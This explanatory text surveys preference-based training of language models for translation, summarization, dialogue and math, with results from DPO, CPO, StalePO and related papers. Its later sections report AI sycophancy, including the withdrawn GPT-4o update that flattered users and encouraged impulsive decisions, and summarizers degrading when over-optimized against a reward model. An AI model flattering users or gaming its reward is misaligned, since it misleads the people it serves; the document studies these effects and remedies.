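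Checking a translation word by word can reveal missing content. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) collected translations of each sentence by a human, ChatGPT and DeepL (or Google Translate for Icelandic, which DeepL did not support). They then used a word aligner, a model that matches words in the source with words in the translation, to measure the share of source words that had a match. The translation with the highest share became the preferred response, and the one with the lowest share became the dispreferred response.

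The researchers removed pairs whose translations differed in coverage by less than five percentage points or had nearly the same meaning. They also removed preferred translations that seemed to copy the source text, because an aligner matches copied words easily. They then trained ALMA-13B with DPO on the remaining pairs, of which there were about 20,000.

Wu and colleagues report fewer hallucinations and omissions but mixed overall quality, with slightly higher BLEU scores and lower scores on COMET, a trained metric that also uses a reference translation. Word coverage is an imperfect goal because it can favor a literal translation over a good free one. In their data, most preferred translations came from ChatGPT, and the aligner rejected many human ones.

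M2PO (Multi-Perspective Multi-Pair Preference Optimization) combines a check for completeness with a general quality score:

1. GPT-4o-mini and the model to be trained each write four translations of a sentence.
2. KIWI-XXL scores each translation from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini then judges how fully it matches the source, and the score is multiplied by 1 for a full match, 0.7 or 0.3 for a partial match, or 0.1 for no match.
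3. The software combines this result with the average log-probability per token under the model in training. The weight of this second part rises from 10% to 90% during training.
4. The best translation forms a pair with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. Training applies the CPO loss to all four pairs, giving more weight to those with larger gaps, and adds a loss for the ranking of all eight translations.

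A fluent translation that omits a clause might score 90 on KIWI-XXL, but if it counts as a weak partial match, its score falls to 27. A complete but clumsy translation that scores 80 keeps its full score.

Wang and colleagues trained GemmaX2-28-9B, a 9-billion-parameter translation model, on about 20,000 source sentences. They tested it on translation between English and each of Chinese, German and Japanese.

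| | Coverage | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| GemmaX2 before preference training | 96.09 | 87.16 |
| SFT | 96.81 | 87.79 |
| DPO | 96.91 | 88.48 |
| CPO | 97.13 | 88.59 |
| M2PO without the check for completeness | 96.99 | 89.28 |
| M2PO without the model's own log-probability | 97.06 | 89.24 |
| M2PO with one pair per sentence | 97.42 | 89.16 |
| M2PO | 97.87 | 89.67 |
| GPT-4o | 97.89 | 89.16 |

The share of translations with coverage between 30 and 80 was 6.1% after CPO and 3.0% after M2PO. Wang and colleagues had found that the model's average log-probability tracked coverage more consistently than the metrics did. Removing the model's own confidence as a training signal lowered both scores, although using it seems circular.

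Human experts rated 450 translations from English, chosen to include many difficult cases. The share of full matches was 72.7% before training and 89.1% after M2PO, compared with 87.1% for GPT-4o-mini. The experts did not rate a model trained with CPO, so their ratings don't show how much M2PO improves on ordinary preference training. M2PO's gains persisted when open models replaced GPT-4o-mini. It scored 89.16 on XCOMET, compared with 88.42 for CPO trained on candidates from the open model alone.

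DPO was only 0.11 XCOMET points behind CPO in these tests, but had failed to improve ALMA. The reason for the difference is unclear, because half of the candidates here came from the model being trained, and the two teams also used different models and training settings. The ALMA-R result is therefore weak evidence against using DPO in translation.

### Newer open models

Open models have improved since ALMA-R. In the same tests by Wang and colleagues, ALMA-R averaged 85.30 on XCOMET, below the 87.16 that GemmaX2 averaged before they applied any preference training. Much of this gap comes from Japanese, which ALMA-R was not trained to translate. Without Japanese, ALMA-R averages 87.07 and GemmaX2 87.53. Aya-expanse-32B, a general-purpose multilingual model, averaged 88.70 over all six directions.

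Researchers also train translation models with online reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and GRPO. For example, MT-R1-Zero (2025) follows the approach of DeepSeek's R1.

### Sentences in context

The methods so far treat each sentence by itself, although the surrounding text can settle what a pronoun refers to or which sense of a word is meant. But context does not always help. In *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the Qwen3-8B model on translation from English into German. Its COMET score was 86.12 without context and 86.13 with it. Choosing the better of the two translations for each sentence would have given 87.17.

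Cross-preference learning uses this difference as a training signal. The model writes two translations without context and two with the preceding text, and COMET ranks all four against a reference. Training compares the two translations within each setting. It also compares the best of the four with both translations from the other setting. If the best one used the context c, the loss for a comparison across settings is

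L = −log σ(β log π(y_w | x, c) − β log π(y_l | x)) − log π(y_w | x, c)

The two responses in this loss have different prompts, so Z(x) does not cancel as it does in the derivation of DPO. Li and colleagues justify the comparison by showing experimentally that the model's log-probabilities have similar scales with and without context.

The table gives COMET scores for Qwen3-8B, averaged over translation from English into six languages.

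| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on both kinds of input, including the data used for the pairs | 87.15 | 87.19 |
| CPO, with a separate model for each setting | 87.51 | 87.58 |
| Cross-preference learning without the pairs across settings | 87.78 | 87.85 |
| Cross-preference learning | 87.99 | 88.06 |

On Kocmi and colleagues' scale for this metric, the full method's gain over SFT corresponds to more than 85% agreement with human judgments. The pairs across settings add 0.21 points, which corresponds to only about 60% agreement. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary preference training on both kinds of input.

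Li and colleagues also tested the trained model on sentences for which GPT-5 judged the context useful. Real context raised the score on a document-level version of COMET from 82.50 to 82.71 for news texts and from 78.06 to 78.70 for spoken language. Random text from other documents left the scores almost unchanged. The model made some use of relevant context and largely ignored irrelevant text. They ran this test only on the fully trained model, so it doesn't show that training on pairs across settings caused this behavior.

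### Old post-edits for a stronger model

Translation companies often replace their systems before they can afford to collect new post-edits. Their existing post-edits may then be worse overall than the new model's translations. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Amazon by training GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on post-edits of older systems' outputs.

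Post-editors usually correct the old system's translation rather than translate the text again, so their versions stay close to it. In the English–Hindi data, 55% of post-edits were closer to the old system's translation than to the new model's, and 24% were closer to the new model's. The new model can still learn from the post-edits, because translators corrected faults that it shares with the old system, such as departures from the company's style guide. Dhaipule and colleagues call a dataset "stale" when many of its preferred responses are better than the new model's output in a few respects and worse in the rest.

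The Hindi data was filtered to about 24,000 examples in which a classifier detected that the translator had made the style more conversational or corrected punctuation. The Turkish data consisted of 10,000 unfiltered examples. Each example included the translator's post-edit as the preferred response, the old system's output as the dispreferred response, and a translation that the new model had produced before training.

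#### The three parts of StalePO

DPO can raise the probability of a post-edit that is worse than the model's own translation. StalePO (Stale Preference Optimization) uses this loss instead:

L = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l) + λ · max(0, −u_b)

Here u_b is the log-ratio for the new model's own earlier translation. The values r_w and r_l are implicit rewards with an extra term:

r = β(u + α · D)

At each position in the response, the software computes the KL divergence between the reference model's and the policy's next-token distributions. D is the sum of these values.

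The first two terms of the loss have the form of APO-Down and lower the probability of both responses. At the start of training, the gradient lowers only the probability of the dispreferred response. Once a gap has opened between the two, it also lowers that of the preferred response, but less strongly. The model learns to avoid the old system's faults without learning to copy the post-edit.

The term with λ is an anchor that adds a penalty if the model's own earlier translation has become less probable than under the reference model, and is zero otherwise. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are −2 for the post-edit and −8 for the old output. Leaving out D, the first two terms give 0.450 − 0.646 = −0.196. If the log-probability of the model's own translation has also fallen by 3, the anchor adds 3 when λ is 1. The first two terms always total between −1 and 1, so the anchor quickly outweighs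 them. It therefore works almost like a fixed limit, which may explain why increasing λ beyond a moderate value brought little benefit.

D controls changes at individual tokens. In the log-ratio of a whole response, a rise at one token can cancel a fall at another, but KL values cannot cancel because they are never negative. When D is added to the DPO loss, training favours a larger D for the preferred response. In StalePO, training favours a smaller D for both responses once the pair is clearly ranked in the right order. This difference may partly explain why D helped in StalePO and did almost nothing in DPO.

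#### Results

Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked for errors in seven categories, including terminology, style, accuracy and fluency, in translations of 5,000 test segments per language. The main measure was the share of segments that passed all seven checks. The table shows changes for Hindi from the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Training | Style | Accuracy | Fluency | All seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
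| SFT on the post-edits | +2.0 | +1.5 | +12.1 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| DPO with the token-level term | +1.4 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| DPO with the anchor | +1.2 | −0.4 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| APO-Down | +2.3 | −1.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| APO-Down with the anchor | +15.4 | −6.4 | +16.9 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | −5.4 | +16.5 | +14.9 |

Professional translators checked 2,000 Hindi segments in the same categories and found that the share passing every check rose by 13.8 points. Fluency rose by 37.3 points and style by 15.9, while accuracy fell by 3.5. For Turkish, which only the LLM judge evaluated, the share rose by 4.6 points with StalePO and fell by 0.2 with DPO.

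The downward push and the anchor each achieved little alone but gained 7.4 points together, and adding the token-level term roughly doubled that gain. Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary, but their results do not fully support this conclusion because they did not test the anchor and the token-level term without the downward push. Each method was also trained only once. Amazon does not publish the pass rates themselves, so the size of the gain relative to the starting level is unknown.

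The gain in Hindi came mostly from replacing formal, Sanskrit-derived words with everyday ones, often English words in Hindi script, as the style guide required. The model sometimes simplified too much, which lowered accuracy. In the human check, most of the lost accuracy came from minor cases of untranslated text, while mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. That may be acceptable for a shopping site, but a company translating contracts or medical instructions would need to examine these errors closely.

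#### When not to use it

StalePO is the wrong choice when the post-edits are better than the new model's translations throughout, because it would make the model less likely to produce good translations, whereas CPO or SFT would train the model to imitate them. It also cannot help when the new model is already better in every respect, because the model has nothing to learn from the post-edits. Before training, a developer can have translators compare a sample of old post-edits with the new model's output, category by category. StalePO is worth trying if the post-edits are better in a few categories and worse in most of the others.

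## Summarization and dialogue

Unlike a translation, which should keep everything in its source, a summary has to leave most of it out. People disagree about what to leave out, which makes summarization a natural task for pairwise comparisons. Dialogue is even more open-ended, because many conversations have no source text to check a reply against.

### Human feedback on Reddit summaries

Ziegler and colleagues' summarizers mostly copied from the source text. A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried again with larger models and supervised the labelers more closely. They used TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters. After filtering, 123,169 posts remained, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Simple copying did badly on these posts. News articles would have been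 a poor test, because the labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary.

The team sent labelers large batches of summary pairs and retrained the models between batches. The summaries came from the current policy, earlier models and the original posters. The researchers also trained the labelers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their choices. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

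The team trained the reward model with the standard Bradley–Terry loss and shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. They then trained policies with PPO and a KL penalty. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They preferred those of a 6.7-billion-parameter policy even more often, about 65% of the time after a correction for length that lowered the figure by about five percentage points.

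Labelers also rated coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality on a seven-point scale. The policies beat the supervised models on all four, most clearly on coverage. Of the larger policy's summaries, 45% received the top overall score, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries. Without any training on news, the larger policy also performed almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, although its summaries were much shorter.

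The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was sensitive to small changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a human-written summary, it scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It was less reliable when a labeler's small edit both improved and shortened a summary. It scored the edited version higher in only 62.6% of these cases, while human evaluators chose it in 76.4%.

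Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8.

Training too hard against an earlier version of the reward model eventually made the summaries worse, and the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. ROUGE, a traditional metric that counts overlap with a human-written summary, was not a good substitute for the reward model. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs from supervised models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the trained policy.

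### DPO on the same comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues used these comparisons to test DPO on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that had already undergone SFT on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. The table shows win rates at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one.

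| | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, temperature 0 | about 61% | 57% |
| News articles, temperature 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News articles, temperature 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

PPO performed best on the Reddit posts at temperature 0. At high temperatures its summaries could be as poor as those of the original GPT-J, while the quality of DPO's summaries varied much less with temperature. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve results, so DPO's gain came from the contrast between the preferred and rejected summaries in each pair. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

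The comparisons suited neither method especially well, because the summaries came from Stiennon and colleagues' models, not GPT-J. The researchers hardly tuned β, so DPO might have done better with more tuning. PPO had the advantage of extra unlabeled Reddit posts. DPO's 61% is not comparable with the 61% in Stiennon and colleagues' paper, which used human judges and different models.

Neither model had been trained on news, and both lost to the human-written summaries there. DPO's ten-point lead suggests that it transfers to new text at least as well as PPO. The lead does not show that either model summarizes news well, especially since labelers in the earlier study had rated those human-written summaries below three sentences copied from the article. Training on very short Reddit summaries may partly explain the poor result.

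### Pairs for factual accuracy

When people choose the better summary overall, accuracy is only one of the things they weigh. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, build pairs that target accuracy and need only source documents:

1. The model writes two summaries of a document. One is the top result of beam search, a method that keeps several promising partial texts while generating. The other is the runner-up, or the text that results from always picking the most probable next token.
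2. Two automatic metrics score both summaries against the document. SBERTScore compares the meanings of sentences, and SummaC estimates whether the document implies the summary.
3. Pairs on which the metrics disagree are dropped, which removes 27% to 37% of them.
4. The model trains on the remaining pairs with DPO.

The next table shows results on the Reddit posts. AlignScore, which was not used for labelling, measures factual consistency from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which ChatGPT preferred the DPO model's summaries.

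| | AlignScore before | After RLHF on overall preferences | After DPO on metric-labelled pairs | DPO preferred to the starting model | DPO preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 0.4 billion parameters | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 47.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 43.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | 89.1 | – | 90.9 | 40.8% | – |

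RLHF on people's overall preferences lowered factual consistency in all three models tested, whereas labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' study rated the RLHF summaries as more accurate. The results may differ because the models and training runs did, or because annotators overlook factual errors, as Hosking and colleagues found. AlignScore is also limited because, like SummaC, it estimates whether one text implies another, so the DPO models may have learned partly what this type of metric rewards.

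ChatGPT preferred the other summaries, and its stated reasons showed that it favoured more detail. The DPO models had left out details that they might have got wrong, so some of their gain in accuracy came from making fewer claims. Whether that gain justifies the lost detail depends on how the summary will be used.

Pairs with similar wording worked best. For BART on news articles, AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 when the two summaries in each pair were nearly identical, but only to 72.0 when one of them came from random sampling. Razin and colleagues' warning about similar pairs did not concern similar wording, so this result does not contradict it.

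Clinical summaries can be tested more strictly because clinicians can count the errors. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had models turn hospital notes into discharge instructions for patients. A detector flagged statements that the notes didn't support, and the model revised its text. These steps were repeated until the detector found nothing more or a limit was reached. The revised version became the preferred response and the first draft the dispreferred one. Clinicians then counted hallucinations and rated quality from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each text.

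| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Hallucinations | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 29 | 4.08 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| SFT on clinicians' instructions | 57 | 3.03 | 4.43 | 4.53 | 3.03 |
| Detection and revision of each summary | 22 | 4.13 | 4.48 | 4.53 | 3.95 |
| DPO on the revisions | 15 | 4.40 | 4.28 | 4.05 | 3.90 |

SFT produced fluent text with almost twice as many hallucinations as the untrained model, likely because clinicians write down things they know from other sources, and the model learned to add such details without having those sources. DPO reduced hallucinations to roughly half the untrained model's count and, unlike repeated revision, adds no work when the model is in use.

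Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, but statements that contradicted the notes stayed at 8. The counts are small, and the gains varied between models. Hallucinations fell from 26 to 13 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but only from 15 to 13 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. A single clinician counted the hallucinations.

### The helpful-and-harmless dialogues

The best-known dialogue comparisons come from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used them to train assistants with RLHF, updating the models about weekly with fresh feedback. The public dataset contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant. Each ends with two replies from a language model and a label showing which one a crowdworker preferred.

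Workers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks, and for harmlessness they also wrote prompts to provoke harmful replies. Separating the tasks matters because the two aims can conflict. For example, refusing to answer is harmless for almost any question but usually unhelpful. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), the models Anthropic trained on both kinds of data were significantly more harmless than those it trained on helpfulness data alone.

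Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the dialogues with a single exchange. They fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the preferred replies and then ran DPO. GPT-4 compared the new replies with the preferred ones in the test data. Among the methods that required little enough computation for practical use, only DPO improved on the preferred replies.

DPO also matched or beat a method that needs much more computation, in which the fine-tuned model generates 128 replies and a reward model picks the best. The researchers used this method as a stand-in for PPO. They had tried a public PPO model trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the base Pythia model. The experiment therefore shows that DPO works for dialogue, but it is not a fair comparison between DPO and a well-tuned PPO model.

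### From human labels to general assistants

Anthropic soon replaced some of the human feedback with a language model's judgments. In *Constitutional AI*, people compared responses for helpfulness, while a model judged harmlessness according to written principles. Zephyr-β, an early DPO model from 2023, was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4. Tülu 3 also used an LLM judge and covered a much wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and following exact instructions.

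Preference training that covers many skills can improve some and worsen others, which an average score would not show. After this training, the *Olmo 3* reasoning model was better at competition mathematics and coding but slightly worse at following instructions, even though more than 19,000 of the prompts for its preference pairs were meant to improve instruction following.

The model's architecture can also affect the results of DPO. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialized parts of the network. When its developers applied DPO with the Olmo 3 preference data, training converged normally, but the model's accuracy on benchmarks fell below that of the SFT model. The same recipe did not cause this drop in a model without experts.

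The developers suspected two mechanisms that spread work evenly across the experts, whose settings had been chosen for earlier stages with much higher learning rates. When they turned both off during DPO, the model became more helpful and kept its reasoning ability, so the preference data had not caused the first result.

Apertus 1.5, an open model family from Switzerland, is one of the best-documented recent examples. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on online pairs, and the 70-billion-parameter model on both offline and online pairs (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). For both sizes, DPO came after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the reverse of the order in Tülu 3. The team published the preference pairs, the pool of responses they were drawn from, and checkpoints from several stages, so others can measure what each stage changed.

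### How preferences can reward agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to please users by agreeing with them even when they are wrong. A sycophantic assistant might praise a bad business plan or drop a correct answer when the user objects. Training on human comparisons can cause this because people tend to prefer replies that match their views.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect in the helpful-and-harmless data. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), they found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

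Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose a user states something false and 30% of the reference model's replies agree. If all agreeing replies have one reward and all correcting replies another, the best policy from the derivation of DPO satisfies

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(Δr/β)

where Δr is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting the user. If judges choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, Δr is 0.2. With β at 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 7.4, and the share of agreeing replies rises from 30% to 76%. If judges choose agreement only 52.5% of the time, the share still rises to 54%. With β at 1 and the 55% preference, it reaches just 34%.

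*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that, when rewards vary among replies, sycophancy increases if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the reference model's high-reward replies. The average label can therefore look harmless even when most of the highest-reward replies are sycophantic.

### How much of it comes from the preference stage

This mechanism does not prove that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy in real models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models. The first test challenged the model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions and counted how often the model abandoned them. In the second, users described their beliefs before asking for the model's opinion, and a score of 50% would mean no tendency to agree. The third examined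 the model's advice, including whether it validated the user's feelings, avoided clear guidance or accepted a doubtful premise.

The table gives sycophancy scores in percent, in the order pre-trained model → SFT → preference training.

| | Giving up correct answers | Agreeing with opinions | Pleasing users in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 |
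| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increases in the advice test came before preference training. SmolLM3's agreement with opinions also rose before SFT, during an intermediate stage not shown in the table. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, another later stage, raised Olmo 3's agreement with opinions by another 11.7 points.

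Yang, Zehr and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. SFT and preference data activated it about equally on average in two of the three model families, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. They conclude that SFT exposes models to more sycophancy. But the number of examples is a weak guide to influence. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings, DPO strengthened a habit far beyond anything in its examples.

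Preferred replies activated the sycophancy direction more than dispreferred ones in all three families, which fits the explanation based on preferences. Some of the SFT data also came from models that had gone through preference training, so that data could have introduced the sycophancy. GPT-4o labelled Tülu 3's pairs, so the result for that model is weak evidence about human votes. The study shows that a developer cannot assume the SFT model is free of sycophancy, but it does not establish where the sycophancy came from.

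Evidence on pre-trained models is also mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes that an early finding of sycophancy before any fine-tuning did not hold for OpenAI's pre-trained models.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout ended on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

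OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why an update made its model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift. It published no measurements that separate the effects of each change, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause.

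The checks before release missed the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the few users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The user trial could not have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because it measured approval, which a sycophantic model is good at winning. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

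OpenAI has since committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. These measures are meant to catch problems in a trained model and don't change how the model is trained.

### Remedies

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a new training target, the policy closest in KL divergence to the usual RLHF solution among all policies no more sycophantic than the original model. In the example above, the model would still agree with the false claim 30% of the time. The relative probabilities of the agreeing replies would match the RLHF solution, as would those of the correcting replies. Training toward this target is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing reply.

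It is hard to identify which replies deserve the penalty. Agreeing with a user who is right is correct, and penalizing all agreement would teach the model to be contrary. The limit also does not reduce sycophancy already in the original model, which can be considerable according to measurements by Yang, Zehr and colleagues.

Subtracting their sycophancy direction from a model's internal activity may reduce sycophancy without further training. On a judge's scale from 0 to 100, the sycophancy score fell from 27.2 to 16.2 for Olmo 3, from 23.0 to 16.8 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 16.2 for Tülu 3, and the replies remained coherent. Because the test used just 20 prompts, only the drop for Olmo 3 is clearly larger than chance variation. The researchers ran the test to check that they had found the right direction, and they recommend starting prevention earlier, with the choice of pre-training and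 SFT data.

### With and without a source

Summaries can be labeled without asking for anyone's opinion, because they can be compared with the source document. A detector can mark an unsupported diagnosis, and a researcher can swap two names in a summary and know that the result is wrong. These checks miss some errors, such as the contradictions that remained in the clinical summaries, but a reader can settle a disputed case by checking the source.

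Some conversations can also be checked against a known answer. A correct answer to a mathematics problem, for example, is still correct if a user disputes it. For personal advice, researchers have to look for inconsistency instead. Yang, Zehr and colleagues used one such test, based on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Each post is paired with a version told by the other party. A model that clears the narrator both times has probably sided with whoever was asking. The test can reveal favouritism, but it does not establish what good advice would have been.

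Where no such test exists, developers can write down what they want from a reply before they collect comparisons. Anthropic did this for harmlessness with a set of written principles. The Apertus team published a charter of values and trained its 8-billion-parameter model to follow it in a separate stage after DPO. A judge can then check replies against the charter as well as compare them with each other, although people may still disagree about what the charter should say.

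## Code and mathematics

In code and mathematics, developers can do much of the judging with tests and known answers, so they can label as many solutions as they can generate. Each solution either passes or fails, but DPO requires pairs, so developers then match solutions that passed with solutions that failed.

### From eight samples to pairs

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem. Three of them (A, B and C) reach the right answer and five (1 to 5) do not. Each correct solution can form a pair with each incorrect one, which gives 3 × 5 = 15 possible pairs. These pairs contain only eight different texts, so they carry less information than 15 separate comparisons would. Developers choose among them in several ways:

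- Pick one pair at random.
- Go through both lists in parallel and restart a list when it runs out: A–1, B–2, C–3, A–4, B–5, C–1 and so on. This uses all the solutions about equally often.
- Score the solutions with a reward model and pair the best correct ones with the worst incorrect ones.
- Train on all 15 pairs and average the loss.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a single random pair with all possible pairs on mathematics problems and found no substantial difference, so a random pair is a reasonable default.

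### Iterative reasoning preference optimization

In the influential early paper *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran iterative DPO with an answer check in place of a reward model. They started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and used the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, which were sorted into correct and incorrect lists. The dataset's human-written solution was added to the correct list so that it was never empty. Going through both lists in parallel gave ten pairs per problem, and each round used 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

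The loss adds an SFT term, averaged over the tokens of the correct solution:

L = L_DPO − α · log π(y_w | x) / |y_w|

Pang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.1. They ran four rounds on GSM8K and three each on MATH (competition problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
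| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO without the SFT term | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO with the SFT term, first round | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| Last round | 81.6 | 20.8 | 86.7 |

Accuracy on GSM8K was 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the four successive rounds, so the fourth added little. Fresh samples mattered more than extra pairs. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after a second round.

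In the first round, neither SFT nor DPO alone came close to the combined loss on GSM8K, while SFT accounted for most of the gain on MATH. DPO alone made correct GSM8K solutions less probable during training, and SFT alone raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones.

Adding the SFT term did not always help in later experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from it in online training, where the probability of correct solutions did not fall much anyway. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), the term made the results worse.

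### Pairs of single steps

A wrong solution to a math problem often begins with correct steps. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of finding the smallest positive x for which x + 4609 is congruent to 2104 modulo 12. The model correctly reduces this to finding the remainder when −2505 is divided by 12. It then adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15, which leads to the answer 6 instead of 3.

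Step-DPO trains on the faulty step alone. To build a pair, the developers:

1. collect solutions with a wrong final answer, written as numbered steps;
2. have GPT-4 or a person find the first wrong step;
3. let the model continue from just before the error until some continuations reach the right answer, and take the first step of one of them as the preferred response.

Step-DPO uses the DPO loss, with the problem and the correct steps so far as the prompt. Lai and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO penalizes the correct early steps of a failed solution, but this happens only if the preferred and rejected solutions begin differently. If they share their opening steps, the log-ratios of those steps are equal and cancel in the margin. Ordinary DPO also lowers the probability of everything after the error, including steps that follow correctly from the wrong number. Step-DPO avoids this.

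With 5,000 pairs, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model rose from 61.7% to 64.1% on MATH, compared with 62.5% for DPO. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 54.8% to 55.8%, compared with 55.0% for DPO. The MATH test has 5,000 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the smaller model's lead over DPO may be chance. When GPT-4, rather than the model itself, wrote the corrected steps, the smaller model reached only 55.1%.

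In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) retested the method and proposed another that uses every step. They trained a process reward model, which scores single steps, with unusually little effort. A model generated 32 solutions per problem, and they labelled every step of a solution good if the final answer was right and bad if it was wrong. Many of these labels are wrong for individual steps, but the errors partly average out over many solutions. The reward model's scores then determine each step's weight in the DPO gradient. The table gives accuracy on MATH in percent.

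| | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Step-DPO gained about one point at most. Plain DPO lost nearly 34 points on Qwen2, although Lai and colleagues had trained the same model with DPO without a similar drop. The two teams used different preference pairs, and their published values of β were 0.05 and 0.4, so the loss reflects the setup more than DPO itself.

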